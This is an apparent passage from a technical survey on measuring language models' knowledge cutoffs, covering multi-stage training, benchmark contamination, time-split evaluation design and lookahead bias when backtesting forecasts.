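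The cutoff date used to label the training facts can be approximate. To simulate knowing the cutoff only to within 12 months either way, the researchers discarded every training fact whose label depended on the exact date. This left 71% of the facts, and in a larger test with 18 types of fact, the AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. But the labels on the test facts still came from the stated cutoff, so the experiment does not show what happens if that date is wrong. Three of the six models, Qwen 2.5 and two versions of Gemma 2, had a stated cutoff of June 2024 and the three lowest AUCs. A wrong date could be one reason, though there were also fewer questions about later years for these models.

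Probes are more useful for catching outdated answers than for measuring a cutoff. In a simulation where only 20% of the answers could be checked against an outside source, choosing them by the probe's score caught 63% of the outdated facts, while choosing them by the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer caught 45%. This result reveals little about what the model has seen. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely offer for closed models.

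## Models trained in several stages

Each batch of text that a developer adds after the main pretraining corpus has its own end date and subjects, so one model can have several knowledge cutoffs. Its knowledge may include news up to one month, new software up to another, and a few events later than both.

### The traces that late data should leave

The table shows what one would expect each addition to do. Distillation means training a model on another model's output.

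| Late data | Accuracy on dated questions | Refusals | Text probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on a recent web crawl | Rises for most subjects, up to the end of the new crawl | Change little until post-training | Recent events and recent wording become easier to predict |
| A small curated set, such as code and mathematics | Rises only for the subjects in the set | Stay high for recent news | Improve mainly on similar text |
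| Distillation from a newer model | Rises for scattered facts that the newer model happened to mention | May copy the newer model's habits | Improve on model-written text, but hardly on recent news |
| Post-training on example answers | Rises for isolated events | Can rise or fall sharply from a certain date | Change little |

Some evidence supports the last entry. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that post-training changed the year that the OLMo 2 models named but left the year implied by their verb tense about the same.

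A late batch of news can also make knowledge fall and then rise again. Suppose that a model's first corpus ends in June, and that the developer later adds news articles that mostly date from the autumn. If the model learns a share a of a month's events from the first corpus and a share b from the later batch, independently and without forgetting, then:

share known = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

| Month | From the first corpus | From the later batch | Known in total |
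|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| June | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| September | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| December | 0% | 15% | 15% |

The June value is low because the first corpus contained little text about June, its last month, and the later batch added little more. With the March value as the upper level, the midpoint is 31%, and a line through these values crosses it in early June, early July and October. A tester who takes the first crossing as the cutoff will place it four months too early. If the questions are equally difficult in every month, the rise after June is hard to explain with a single corpus.

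Post-training can move a model's measured cutoff without any new pretraining text. Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with further post-training. On the LLMLagBench leaderboard from Pęzik and colleagues, Meta's version averages 0.62 out of 2 for 2023 and has changepoints in February and September 2023. Nvidia's version averages 0.22 and has only the February changepoint, so its knowledge seems to end seven months earlier. Nvidia cannot have removed anything from Meta's pretraining data, but its version may decline more questions. It may also have lost some knowledge, since its average for 2022 is lower too (1.16, compared with 1.43).

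### What continued pretraining adds and erases

A model can lose old knowledge as it gains new knowledge, so a study of continued pretraining has to measure both. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) does this by separating three kinds of facts: those that never change, which the model should keep; those that have changed, which it should update; and those that appear only in the new text. The researchers trained models on recent news articles and tested the new facts with fill-in-the-blank statements.

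The most encouraging results come from *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which further trained six models on web crawls from after their cutoffs. Accuracy on questions about the period before the cutoff also improved for five of the six. The study found little forgetting and concluded that the quality of the new text determined whether the extra training was worthwhile. New crawls share many pages with old ones, so training on them may reinforce what a model has already learned.

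Li and colleagues found much more forgetting in their *TiC-LM* experiments. Models trained only on each new month's web crawl became significantly worse at predicting text from earlier months. Preventing this required replay, which means mixing old text into the new. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model can get worse at predicting old web pages and still answer questions about old facts.

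Replay can fail to protect facts it leaves out. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) further trained an existing model on ordinary web text and 5,324 facts that had changed between 2001 and 2023, such as who coached a team. The model kept its historical knowledge of those facts, but on similar facts that the replay left out, it lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had originally got right. A late training stage can therefore lower scores for years long before the cutoff, and a tester who uses those years as the upper level will set the threshold too low.

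A model learns more from late text about subjects that its earlier training data covered well. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained small models on documents about particular people and places. The models learned little about the rarely mentioned ones, and never learned some of them. This happened even when OLMo was trained on documents from its own pretraining data, so an unfamiliar style can't be the reason. A model should therefore learn more from a late batch about a president's latest decision than about a newcomer's first appearance in the news.

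In the same study, researchers trained a one-billion-weight Llama model on the documents for 100 passes. Its perplexity on them fell and then leveled off, while its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Developers are unlikely to repeat a batch that often, but the result is a reason not to treat low perplexity on recent news as proof that a model can answer questions about it.

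*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models 20 invented facts one after another and then asked questions the models had not seen. The models used a fact better if they had learned it from varied examples than from one text repeated. A model should therefore show clearer knowledge of an event that a late batch covers in 50 different articles than of one covered by a single press release repeated 50 times.

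A model may also learn more from text that comes late in training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that it kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. It learned a larger share of the facts that appeared in the last 20,000 steps than in any earlier interval. Little training follows late text, so the model also has less opportunity to forget it. A small final dataset could therefore affect test results more than its size suggests.

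### OLMo 2, where the stages are known

For most models, outsiders can only guess where one stage ended and the next began. OLMo 2 is an exception, because Ai2 publishes the training data, the processing steps and the training history. It was pretrained in two stages, first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller mix of curated, higher-quality text.

At the end of each stage, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* applied the verb-tense method, which finds the year at which a model switches from "was" to "is" or "will". It also counted the same patterns in samples of the training text. One count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and the other included any sentence containing both a year and one of the verbs.

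| Source of the estimate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with one billion weights | 2021 | 2023 |
| Model with seven billion weights | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact phrases in the text | 2020 | 2024 |
| Years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The implied year moved forward by two years between the stages for both models, and both counts moved in the same direction. When the researchers tested the smaller model at many points in training, the implied year was between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage and 2023 or 2024 throughout the second, so the shift came with the new data rather than gradually with more training.

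The method does not show when the text of either stage ended. A corpus that runs to 2023 but consists mostly of older pages can produce an estimate of 2021. The second stage may have changed the mix of years without adding text from later years.

The other signals did not change in the same way. The smaller model's average answer to a direct question about the current year went back from 2015 to 2011 between the stages, while the larger model's stayed at 2016. The finished base models still fit late-2018 versions of Wikipedia best. Dating OLMo 2 by its verb tenses would therefore make its Wikipedia knowledge seem about five years more recent than it is.

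No one has published scores on dated-event questions for each stage of OLMo 2. Ai2 has released models from different points in training, so anyone could ask them the same questions and search the training data for each event. The results would show how much a known batch of text added late in training shifts the measured knowledge cutoff.

### Claude Sonnet 4's three levels

For Claude Sonnet 4, Pęzik and colleagues found changepoints in February 2023 and December 2024. The average score was 1.25 out of 2 before the first changepoint and 0.93 between the two. After the second, it was 0.05, and the model declined to answer 95.1% of questions. They suggest that Anthropic first pretrained the model on text up to early 2023, then added selected updates or a limited amount of newer text up to late 2024. If so, they write, the declared cutoff may hide a drop in scores that began nearly two years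 earlier.

The second changepoint is convincing evidence of a training stage because it falls one month before the January 2025 cutoff that the researchers list and three months before the March 2025 date that Anthropic gives for the training data. The first is weaker evidence because that drop came from refusals.

Sonnet 4's monthly scores on Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard contain a sign of separate training stages. They fell from 1.32 in August 2023 to 0.54 in April 2024, then recovered to 1.21 in November. PELT, the procedure used to detect changepoints, averaged the dip and the recovery into a single level of 0.93.

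Harder questions don't seem to explain the dip. The next table compares four months around the low point with four later months, using other models with knowledge of events from both periods.

| Model | March to June 2024 | August to November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Grok 3 | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| Grok 4 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.88 | 1.73 |

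Sonnet 4 gained 0.45 points, three times as much as any of the others. With about 120 questions in each period, the gain is between three and four standard errors, though picking the periods after seeing the scores makes the result look stronger than it is.

The timing also suggests training in stages. The score of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell from 1.18 in February 2024 to 0.17 in April, just as Sonnet 4's dip began. Sonnet 4 also gave April 2024 as its own cutoff. This evidence would fit a first corpus that ended in spring 2024, with thin coverage of its last months, and a later addition that covered the second half of the year better. Anthropic has not confirmed these stages. Post-training could have produced the same dip by making the model more cautious about answering questions on that spring. A test that required an answer to every question would show whether it did.

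GPT-5 shows the same pattern more weakly. Its score falls to 1.34 for December 2023, soon after GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October, and recovers to 1.86 by May 2024. This could mean OpenAI trained an older base model further on newer text. But the low score is based on about 30 questions, so it could also be chance.

### Why so many models change in February 2023

The February 2023 changepoint in Sonnet 4 also appears in other models. The 12 models that share it in the paper by Pęzik and colleagues come from nine developers, and it is the first changepoint for 17 of the 44 models on the later leaderboard. A shared cause is therefore likely.

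The eight models in the next table, which all scored well on events from at least early 2024, can serve as a first control.

| Model | 2022 | 2023 | February 2023 | March 2023 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 1.07 | 1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
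| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.43 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.96 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| GPT-5 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.78 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.83 |

Six of the eight models scored at least 0.3 points lower in March 2023 than in February. The March questions were probably harder than usual, or about events with less coverage. If a model's scores are already falling, a hard month can put the changepoint at the end of February. That would explain why so many models have the same changepoint.

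Harder questions throughout 2023 are not enough to explain why some models' scores stayed lower for the rest of the year. The first four models in the table averaged 0.16 to 0.28 points lower for 2023 than for 2022, while the last four hardly changed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answer so many questions correctly that harder ones might barely affect their scores, but DeepSeek-V3.1's score had plenty of room to fall and didn't.

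The remaining explanations are less web text about 2023, more cautious post-training, and several developers' use of a public crawl that ended in early 2023. A shared crawl would give their models a real training boundary at the same date. This is at least possible, since FalconRW's web text ended in February 2023 and many developers use Common Crawl.

A better control would be an open model that was trained on a single corpus extending well past 2023, has a middling score and must answer every question. If its score also drops after February 2023, the cause lies in the questions or in the web text. If its score stays level while those of models trained in several stages drop, separate stages or a shared crawl become more likely explanations.

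Two further checks would show whether accuracy falls because the later questions are harder or because the web text contains less about later events. The tester could give the model the article that contains each answer. If accuracy still falls in March 2023, the questions are harder. The tester could also count the documents about each event in the open corpus to see whether later events have fewer. Until someone runs these checks, the February changepoints should not count as evidence of how any of these models was trained.

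### Claude models since Opus 4.7

A shared boundary can suggest that models from one developer came from the same pretraining run. In August 2026, Shankar compared Claude models on his eight-option quiz. All the models from Opus 4.7 onward lost accuracy around late December 2025, and he concluded that they came from the same pretraining run. The declared dates are consistent with this, since Anthropic gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

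This would fit Shankar's description of industry practice. One team spends months pretraining a base model while others improve the post-training of the previous one, so several releases can share a base. Companies also distill a large model into smaller ones. Version numbers don't reliably show which releases share a base. Shankar thinks GPT-5.6 has a different base from GPT-5.5, despite the small change in number, because its knowledge ends later.

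He calls all his results estimates and warns that some of his speculation could be completely wrong. He assumes that a base model is finished soon after its data ends. If that is wrong, his dates could be off by a fixed amount, and the shared boundary might really be in January 2026. A shared date is also more direct evidence of similar data than of a shared base, because two separate training runs on the same corpus would have the same boundary. Comparing which individual questions the models miss would be a stronger test of a shared base, because models with the same base should tend to miss the same obscure facts.

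Claude Opus 5 is the exception among these models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 as the cutoff for both the model's reliable knowledge and its training data, four months later than for Fable 5. Yet the model showed no more knowledge than those with January cutoffs, even when Shankar varied the questions and asked about software packages.

Anthropic's documents are consistent with several explanations. The *System Card* (2026) calls Opus 5 an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and gives its knowledge cutoff as May 2026. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes datasets with different cutoff dates, some of which Anthropic collected as late as July, the month it released the model. The summary doesn't name an earlier model that Opus 5 depends on, but an unreleased base model might not count as one.

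The newest data may have been small or specialized. Anthropic mentions crawling websites for technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document sharing and mathematics, but doesn't mention news. A late batch of such text could improve the model's coding without teaching it about the spring's events. But it should also have taught the model some new package versions, and Shankar found no sign that it did.

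Model-written text would explain his results better. Both documents say that Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models, and the training summary adds that some of it came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. If a model whose knowledge ends in January writes a million worked solutions in May, the solutions date from May but contain no news from after January. The declared cutoff would then reflect when Anthropic made the data rather than how recent the events in it are. This is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's use of the same date for reliable knowledge.

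Refusals are a less likely cause, because the quiz is multiple choice, with eight options per question. But the midpoint rule could miss a small amount of later knowledge. If Opus 5 knew one in twenty events from February to May 2026, its accuracy for those months would rise by only a few points, and the midpoint would stay in December.

To look for such knowledge, a tester could give Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the same questions about those four months. If Opus 4.8 gets 15% right by guessing and Opus 5 gets 20%, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors with 200 questions, but about three with 1,000. The questions should cover software, mathematics and reference material as well as news, since training on a specialized dataset would raise scores only in the subjects it covers. Until someone runs this test, an evaluator should assume that Opus 5 may have seen text from any month up to its release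 on 24 July 2026.

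## Choosing benchmark items a model cannot have seen

Evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items such as programming problems or medical cases. The simplest way to keep memory from inflating a score is to use only items that appeared after the model's training data ended. Many evaluators also use a time-split design, comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its cutoff.

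A lower score on items from after the cutoff suggests that the model had memorized some of the older items, but the newer items may instead be harder, or the model may know less about their subjects. A steady score doesn't rule out memorization, because the way people write or choose the items can hide its effect.

### A natural experiment with GPT-4

In March 2023, Horace He posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest older problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 8,116 Codeforces problems and more than 800 mathematical puzzles from Project Euler in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), presented at a conference in 2024 as *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* Both models had a declared cutoff of September 2021, and both sites had been adding problems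 for more than a decade, so comparing problems from before and after the cutoff approximated an experiment.

The researchers counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code repositories on GitHub, to separate the effect of memorization from that of difficulty. A model that had learned solutions from the web should do better on problems that appeared more often, but only among those published before its cutoff.

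GPT-4's results fit this prediction. After adjustment for difficulty ratings, its odds of passing a Codeforces test case rose by 4.5% (95% interval 3.9% to 5.1%) with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count for problems from before the cutoff. For problems from after the cutoff, the odds did not rise (−1.4% to 1.4%). If widely copied problems were just easier, the link should have continued after the cutoff.

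The evidence for GPT-3.5 Turbo is weaker because its intervals before and after the cutoff overlap. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 73 newest problems, so there was no variation to explain. The GitHub counts also did not predict whether the models could recall a problem's title, although one might expect them to if the models had memorized whole problems.

### LiveCodeBench

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench*, a time-split benchmark that can be extended with new problems. They collected 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, labeled each with its contest date, and tested 52 models. If a model had no declared cutoff, they used its release date. Users can see the scores for any range of contest dates.

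The clearest drop came from a DeepSeek base model with 33 billion weights. About 60% of the programs it wrote for May 2023 problems from the contest site LeetCode passed every test, but almost none did for September problems. GPT-4o's score also fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, just after its declared cutoff.

Scores on problems from a second site, AtCoder, stayed fairly stable for all the models. The models whose LeetCode scores dropped had probably trained on many LeetCode solutions but few from AtCoder. Harder LeetCode problems are a less likely explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo, whose declared cutoff of April 2023 came before the first problem in the set, showed no drastic change in score over the same months. AtCoder supplied just over half of the problems, so an average over the whole benchmark would have hidden much of the drop.

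### AntiLeakBench

A problem can be new to a benchmark without being new to the web. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, therefore build questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff. Their program works in four steps:

1. It searches Wikidata for a fact that changed after the cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023.
2. It checks that the new value differs from the old one, which excludes a player who returns to his previous team.
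3. It finds a version of a relevant Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that the summary mentions both the player and the new team.
4. It writes a question from a template and places the article in the prompt.

Updates take little work because no one has to write or check the questions by hand. Three people checked a sample of 200 and judged about 97% of the answers correct.

The researchers tested 12 models on facts from before and after their cutoffs, using 1,090 basic questions about 2022 and 819 about May 2023 to July 2024. Most models did worse after their cutoffs. In a multiple-choice version, Mistral Nemo's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and the share of questions for which it chose the outdated answer rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

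Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. But the article in the prompt contains the answer, so the test measures reading as well as memory. The model's memory agrees with articles from before the cutoff but conflicts with later ones, and the rise in outdated answers suggests that the model sometimes answers from memory instead of the article. The later score may therefore be lower than that of an equally good reader with no memory of the subject, in which case the drop overstates how much the earlier score was inflated.

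The researchers call their questions strictly contamination-free, but this is only as certain as the cutoffs, and three of the 12 were estimates.

### Benchmarks that keep adding items

A rolling benchmark needs a steady supply of new items, or even its latest ones will soon predate new models' cutoffs. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) used 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, the latest from April 2025, so none is new to a model with a 2026 cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, points out that even an up-to-date benchmark has only a few months of unseen tasks for the newest models.

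LiveBench covers mathematics, coding, language and other subjects. According to *Position* (2026), it replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set changes in about six months. But if LiveBench always replaces the oldest questions first, a model whose training data ended three months before the latest update could still have seen half the set.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) uses dates to check whether a model could have seen its tasks. It turns bug reports and feature requests from GitHub into tasks for coding agents, records when each report and its fix appeared, and marks any result that includes reports from before the model's release. It also runs each model five times to show how much the score varies by chance.

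MathArena, a set of mathematics benchmarks, has retired its competition problems and moved to questions from recent research. The paper describing it, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reports that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are almost always very consistent, and cites this as a sign that MathArena's protection against contamination works. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the editions also differ in content, and steady scores can hide contamination.

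### Harder items and changed subjects

To check whether the newer items are simply harder, a tester can give the same items to a control model whose exposure does not change at the first model's cutoff. The control may have trained on all the items or on none of them. In either case, a change in its score at that date reflects the items, and the tester can subtract it:

excess drop = (model before − model after) − (control before − control after)

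If a model's score falls from 50% to 36% while the control's falls from 70% to 65%, the excess drop is 14 − 5 = 9 percentage points.

Zhang and Stadie applied this to LiveCodeBench, using models whose cutoffs came after the problems as controls. They compared scores on problems from the 160 days before and after each tested model's cutoff. GPT-4o's score dropped 9.0 points more than the controls' did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped 9.5 points more. Neither model had a significant drop when they moved the split to other dates, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the results.

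The same method gave less clear results for four newer models. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 had almost no excess drop. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had an excess drop of 5.1 points at its July 2024 cutoff, which could be chance, and larger drops at splits in April and May. Its training data may have included contest solutions from that spring, with no sharp end date.

GPT-5's result was −11.9 points, which contamination can't explain. The controls had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so Zhang and Stadie treat this as a failed control. A tester should therefore check that the model and the control follow the same trend in a period when neither one's exposure changes.

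The effect of memory on scores also depends on the subject. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks from before and after its cutoff. In Java, it solved 52.0% of the earlier tasks and 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, the shares were 35.8% and 21.6%, while in OCaml and Haskell they were low in both periods. The paper's explanation is that the web contains little OCaml or Haskell code. Scores that are already low also have little room to fall. A change in the mix of subjects can therefore lower the average, as with news questions, so testers should compare scores within each subject.

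In medicine, a lower score on cases from after a model's cutoff can mean that its knowledge is out of date. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models scored lower, by up to four points, on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, and it attributed this to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. To tell the two causes apart, a tester could add the current guideline to the prompt. If the score recovers, the model lacked the new information.

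Outdated answer keys can lower a model's score on older items and hide a drop on newer ones. *Time Waits for No Benchmark* found that the answers in widely used benchmarks often no longer match the facts. A model that gives the current answer to an old question then gets no credit. Testers should recheck the old answers before they compare periods.

How a tester averages scores can also hide a drop. *InteractBench* (2026) looked for contamination by averaging each model's score over all problems from a given year onward, then moving the starting year forward. The averages changed gradually for six models. But suppose a model solves 50% of the problems from each year up to 2023 and 30% of those from 2024 and 2025. With equal numbers of problems each year, the averages starting in 2020 to 2024 are 43%, 42%, 40%, 37% and 30%. These decline gradually, while separate scores for each year would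 show the sudden 20-point drop between 2023 and 2024.

### Rewritten and republished items

A new item may be an old one in different words. Contest organizers reuse ideas, and exam questions reappear on other sites. If the model was trained on the older version, its score on the "new" items is too high, and the drop from its score on pre-cutoff items is too small. Testers should search the web and open training corpora for earlier versions of each item. Jain and colleagues note that simple rephrasing can defeat exact text matching, so a person who knows the subject should also compare the solutions.

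Rewriting source text as questions can also remove a drop in scores after a model's cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions from recent mathematics and physics papers and gave them to eight models. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then removed words from the abstracts of similar papers and asked models to fill the gaps. On one set of abstracts, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on those from after their cutoffs. On a second set, three other models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower.

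GPT-4 and GPT-4o also no longer had a clear drop on 400 LiveCodeBench problems after a model rewrote the problem statements without changing the solutions. But rewriting does not always remove the drop. On questions about current events, it only reduced GPT-4o mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers from OLMo 2's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for questions with missing words and 17.5% of the time for rewritten questions. Forty papers is a small sample, but the difference is large. The model had trained on every one of these papers, so a steady score on rewritten questions does not show that the source material was absent from the training data.

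This matters less to an evaluator who only wants a fair score. If rewriting makes an item hard to recognize, the model has to work out more of the answer. But the evaluator should not use the steady score to date the training data.

### Early answers and late training data

Some answers circulate before their official date. Wikidata dates Messi's time at Inter Miami from 15 July 2023, but he had announced the move in June. A model with training data through June could have learned about it, although AntiLeakBench would treat the question as new. Programmers may also discuss a software bug for months before someone fixes it. Testers should date each item by the first public appearance of either the question or the answer.

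Training data can also run past the declared cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives two examples. Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on data up to September 2025 and post-trained it on data up to May 2026. xAI trained Grok 4.6 partly on supplementary data that it generated as late as June 2026.

A tester can check for training data from after the declared cutoff by also splitting the items at the model's release date. *Enhancing LLMs in Long Code Translation through Instrumentation and Program State Alignment* (2025) did this to test a method of translating programs between languages, using problems from 39 AtCoder contests and a DeepSeek model whose weights came out in November 2023. The method helped about equally on problems from before and after the cutoff, and on problems from before and after the release. This is good evidence that contamination doesn't explain the benefit, but the model's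 scores could still be inflated, since contamination might raise them equally with and without the method.

Every benchmark item eventually stops being new. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) says that people quickly copy new benchmarks to repositories and forums, and that these copies can enter later training data. It adds that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak through distillation or continued pretraining.

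Some researchers keep a test set private until they publish it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used such a set to test 20 models on company reports, and also compared models with different cutoffs to look for remaining contamination. Keeping the set private hides the questions and answers, but companies normally publish their annual reports, so a model may have seen the source text.

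### Why ignorance of the news proves little

A model that fails every question about the news from May may still have trained on specialized test items from May. Models learn about news mainly from large web crawls, while programming problems and worked solutions can be added at a later stage of training, in small specialized datasets. Nemotron's last eight months of data were for post-training, which may have included many coding exercises and little news.

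Two models of similar age can also differ greatly in what they have seen. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested recent base models for leaked benchmark items. It found that 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark from 2021, had leaked to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base along with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Both models are years newer than HumanEval, so no one could have predicted the difference from their cutoffs.

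Testers should therefore look for signs that the model has seen the test items themselves. One method is to ask the model for information that the prompt does not contain. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study in which models saw only the description of a software bug and had to name the faulty file. They were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on projects outside it. Some of this gap may come from general familiarity with famous projects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes audits that provide stronger evidence. In 23% of its attempts, an agent stated hidden test requirements that it had never received, while its predecessor never did this.

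A tester who can identify the leaked items can adjust the score in two ways. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes marking them all wrong and keeping the total number of items the same. This gives a conservative lower bound, because the model could probably have solved some of them without the leak. The tester can also leave them out, which is fairer if they are about as difficult as the rest.

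Contamination also matters less when a model can solve the items anyway. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated items from SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for models from 2025. The paper concludes that newer models generalize better.

### Choosing the start date

An evaluator can start a set of unseen items at one of four dates: the declared cutoff, the measured boundary, the latest demonstrated knowledge plus a margin, or the release date. A later date makes it less likely that the model has seen the items, but leaves fewer to choose from.

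Suppose a benchmark adds 40 items a month from January to September 2026. Wren, another invented model, has a declared cutoff in January, has been shown to know about an event in March, and came out in June. Its true score on unseen items is 60%. The standard errors in the table come from the earlier formula.

| Start | Months used | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the declared cutoff | February to September | 320 | 2.7 points |
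| Two months after the latest demonstrated knowledge | June to September | 160 | 3.9 points |
| After release | July to September | 120 | 4.5 points |

The declared cutoff is a poor choice for Wren, because the model knows about an event two months after it. The measured boundary would be no safer, because a model can have trained on plenty of text from after that date.

The two-month margin allows for events that Wren's training data covers too thinly for it to recall. No one has established how long such a margin should be, and a margin can't rule out late post-training data. For Wren, using the margin instead of the release date adds only June's 40 items, some of which appeared before the release. A margin could be worth the risk for a model like gpt-oss-120b, which came out 13 months after its declared cutoff.

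Starting after the declared cutoff seems attractive because the standard error is so much smaller. But suppose that 10% of the 320 items leaked and that Wren always solves those. Its score would then be:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%

The extra four points are more than the 1.8 points of standard error that the evaluator avoids by not waiting for the release date. Adding items reduces only the random error, so with 3,200 items and the same share of leaks, the 95% interval would run from about 62% to 66% and exclude the true score.

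If the evaluator could identify the 32 leaked items, marking them wrong would give 54%, and leaving them out would give the correct 60%.

In the worst case, a model always solves a leaked item. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed an experiment in which researchers inserted test items into a model's pretraining data. For a model with eight billion weights, one copy raised accuracy on those items by about one point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points. A few copies on the web may therefore have little effect on accuracy, but a popular solution on hundreds of sites could raise it substantially.

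The time split would probably miss Wren's leak. Only the 200 items from February to June could have leaked, so Wren would score about 66% on those and 60% on the 120 later ones. The standard error of that 6-point gap is 5.6 points, so the evaluator would need about seven times as many items for the gap to reach three standard errors. Finding no significant drop is therefore not a good reason to add the earlier items to the test.

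The release date is the best default, as long as Wren's weights stay the same and search is off. The evaluator can report the score on the 200 earlier items separately, as *Beyond Passing Tests* does with contaminated and post-cutoff results. To compare several models, the evaluator should use only items dated after the latest release among them, so that every model gets the same unseen items. Similarly, after finding the drop in DeepSeek's scores, Jain and colleagues compared all the models on problems from September 2023 onward, which left 349 of the 511.

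If 120 items are too few, the evaluator can wait. By the end of December, the benchmark would have 240 items from after Wren's release, and the standard error would be 3.2 points.

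## Testing forecasts on past events

The surest way to test how well a model forecasts is to ask it about future events, but the outcomes can take months or years to arrive. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which the model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date, so they can score the forecasts immediately. But if the training data contained the outcomes, the score partly measures memory, a problem economists call lookahead bias.

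### How recall passes for foresight

Economists have long backtested ordinary statistical models. They fit a model to the data up to one month, forecast the months after it, then add another month of data and repeat, so the model never has access to later data. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) explains that language models can't be tested this way because their weights stay fixed after training on text from the whole period. Only the few outcomes from after a model's release are certain to be new to it. Inflation, for example, gives 12 monthly outcomes a year, compared with 240 over the previous 20 years.

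A model that remembers a few outcomes can appear to be good at forecasting. Suppose Heron can't predict whether a share price will rise or fall, but remembers 10% of the outcomes and guesses the rest. It will be right 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55% of the time. Over 1,000 forecasts, that is about three standard errors above chance, and an investor could mistake it for a profitable strategy. The advantage would disappear once Heron had to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. An evaluator who trusted Heron's declared cutoff of October 2025 could mistake recall for skill on any event between then and March 2026, when its training data actually ended.

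Jia cites an audit of five systems that use language models to trade. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% after the models' cutoffs. Some of the fall could reflect different market conditions.

### Economic data and share prices that models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a language model for past values of economic and financial variables. It often reproduced values from before its cutoff almost exactly. Neither telling it to respect an earlier cutoff date nor masking (hiding names and other identifying details) prevented this.

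Models also make mistakes about what information was available at the time. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) found that models recalled some recent US statistics precisely, but mixed the first published figures with later revisions. The models could often recall when an agency had released a particular figure, but across many data series, a model was likely on any given day to treat at least one unreleased figure as already published. A model that follows an instruction to answer as of 1 May may therefore still use a figure released in mid-May.

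Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a statistical test for whether such memories affect forecasts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They then read off the probability of each answer and calculated

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

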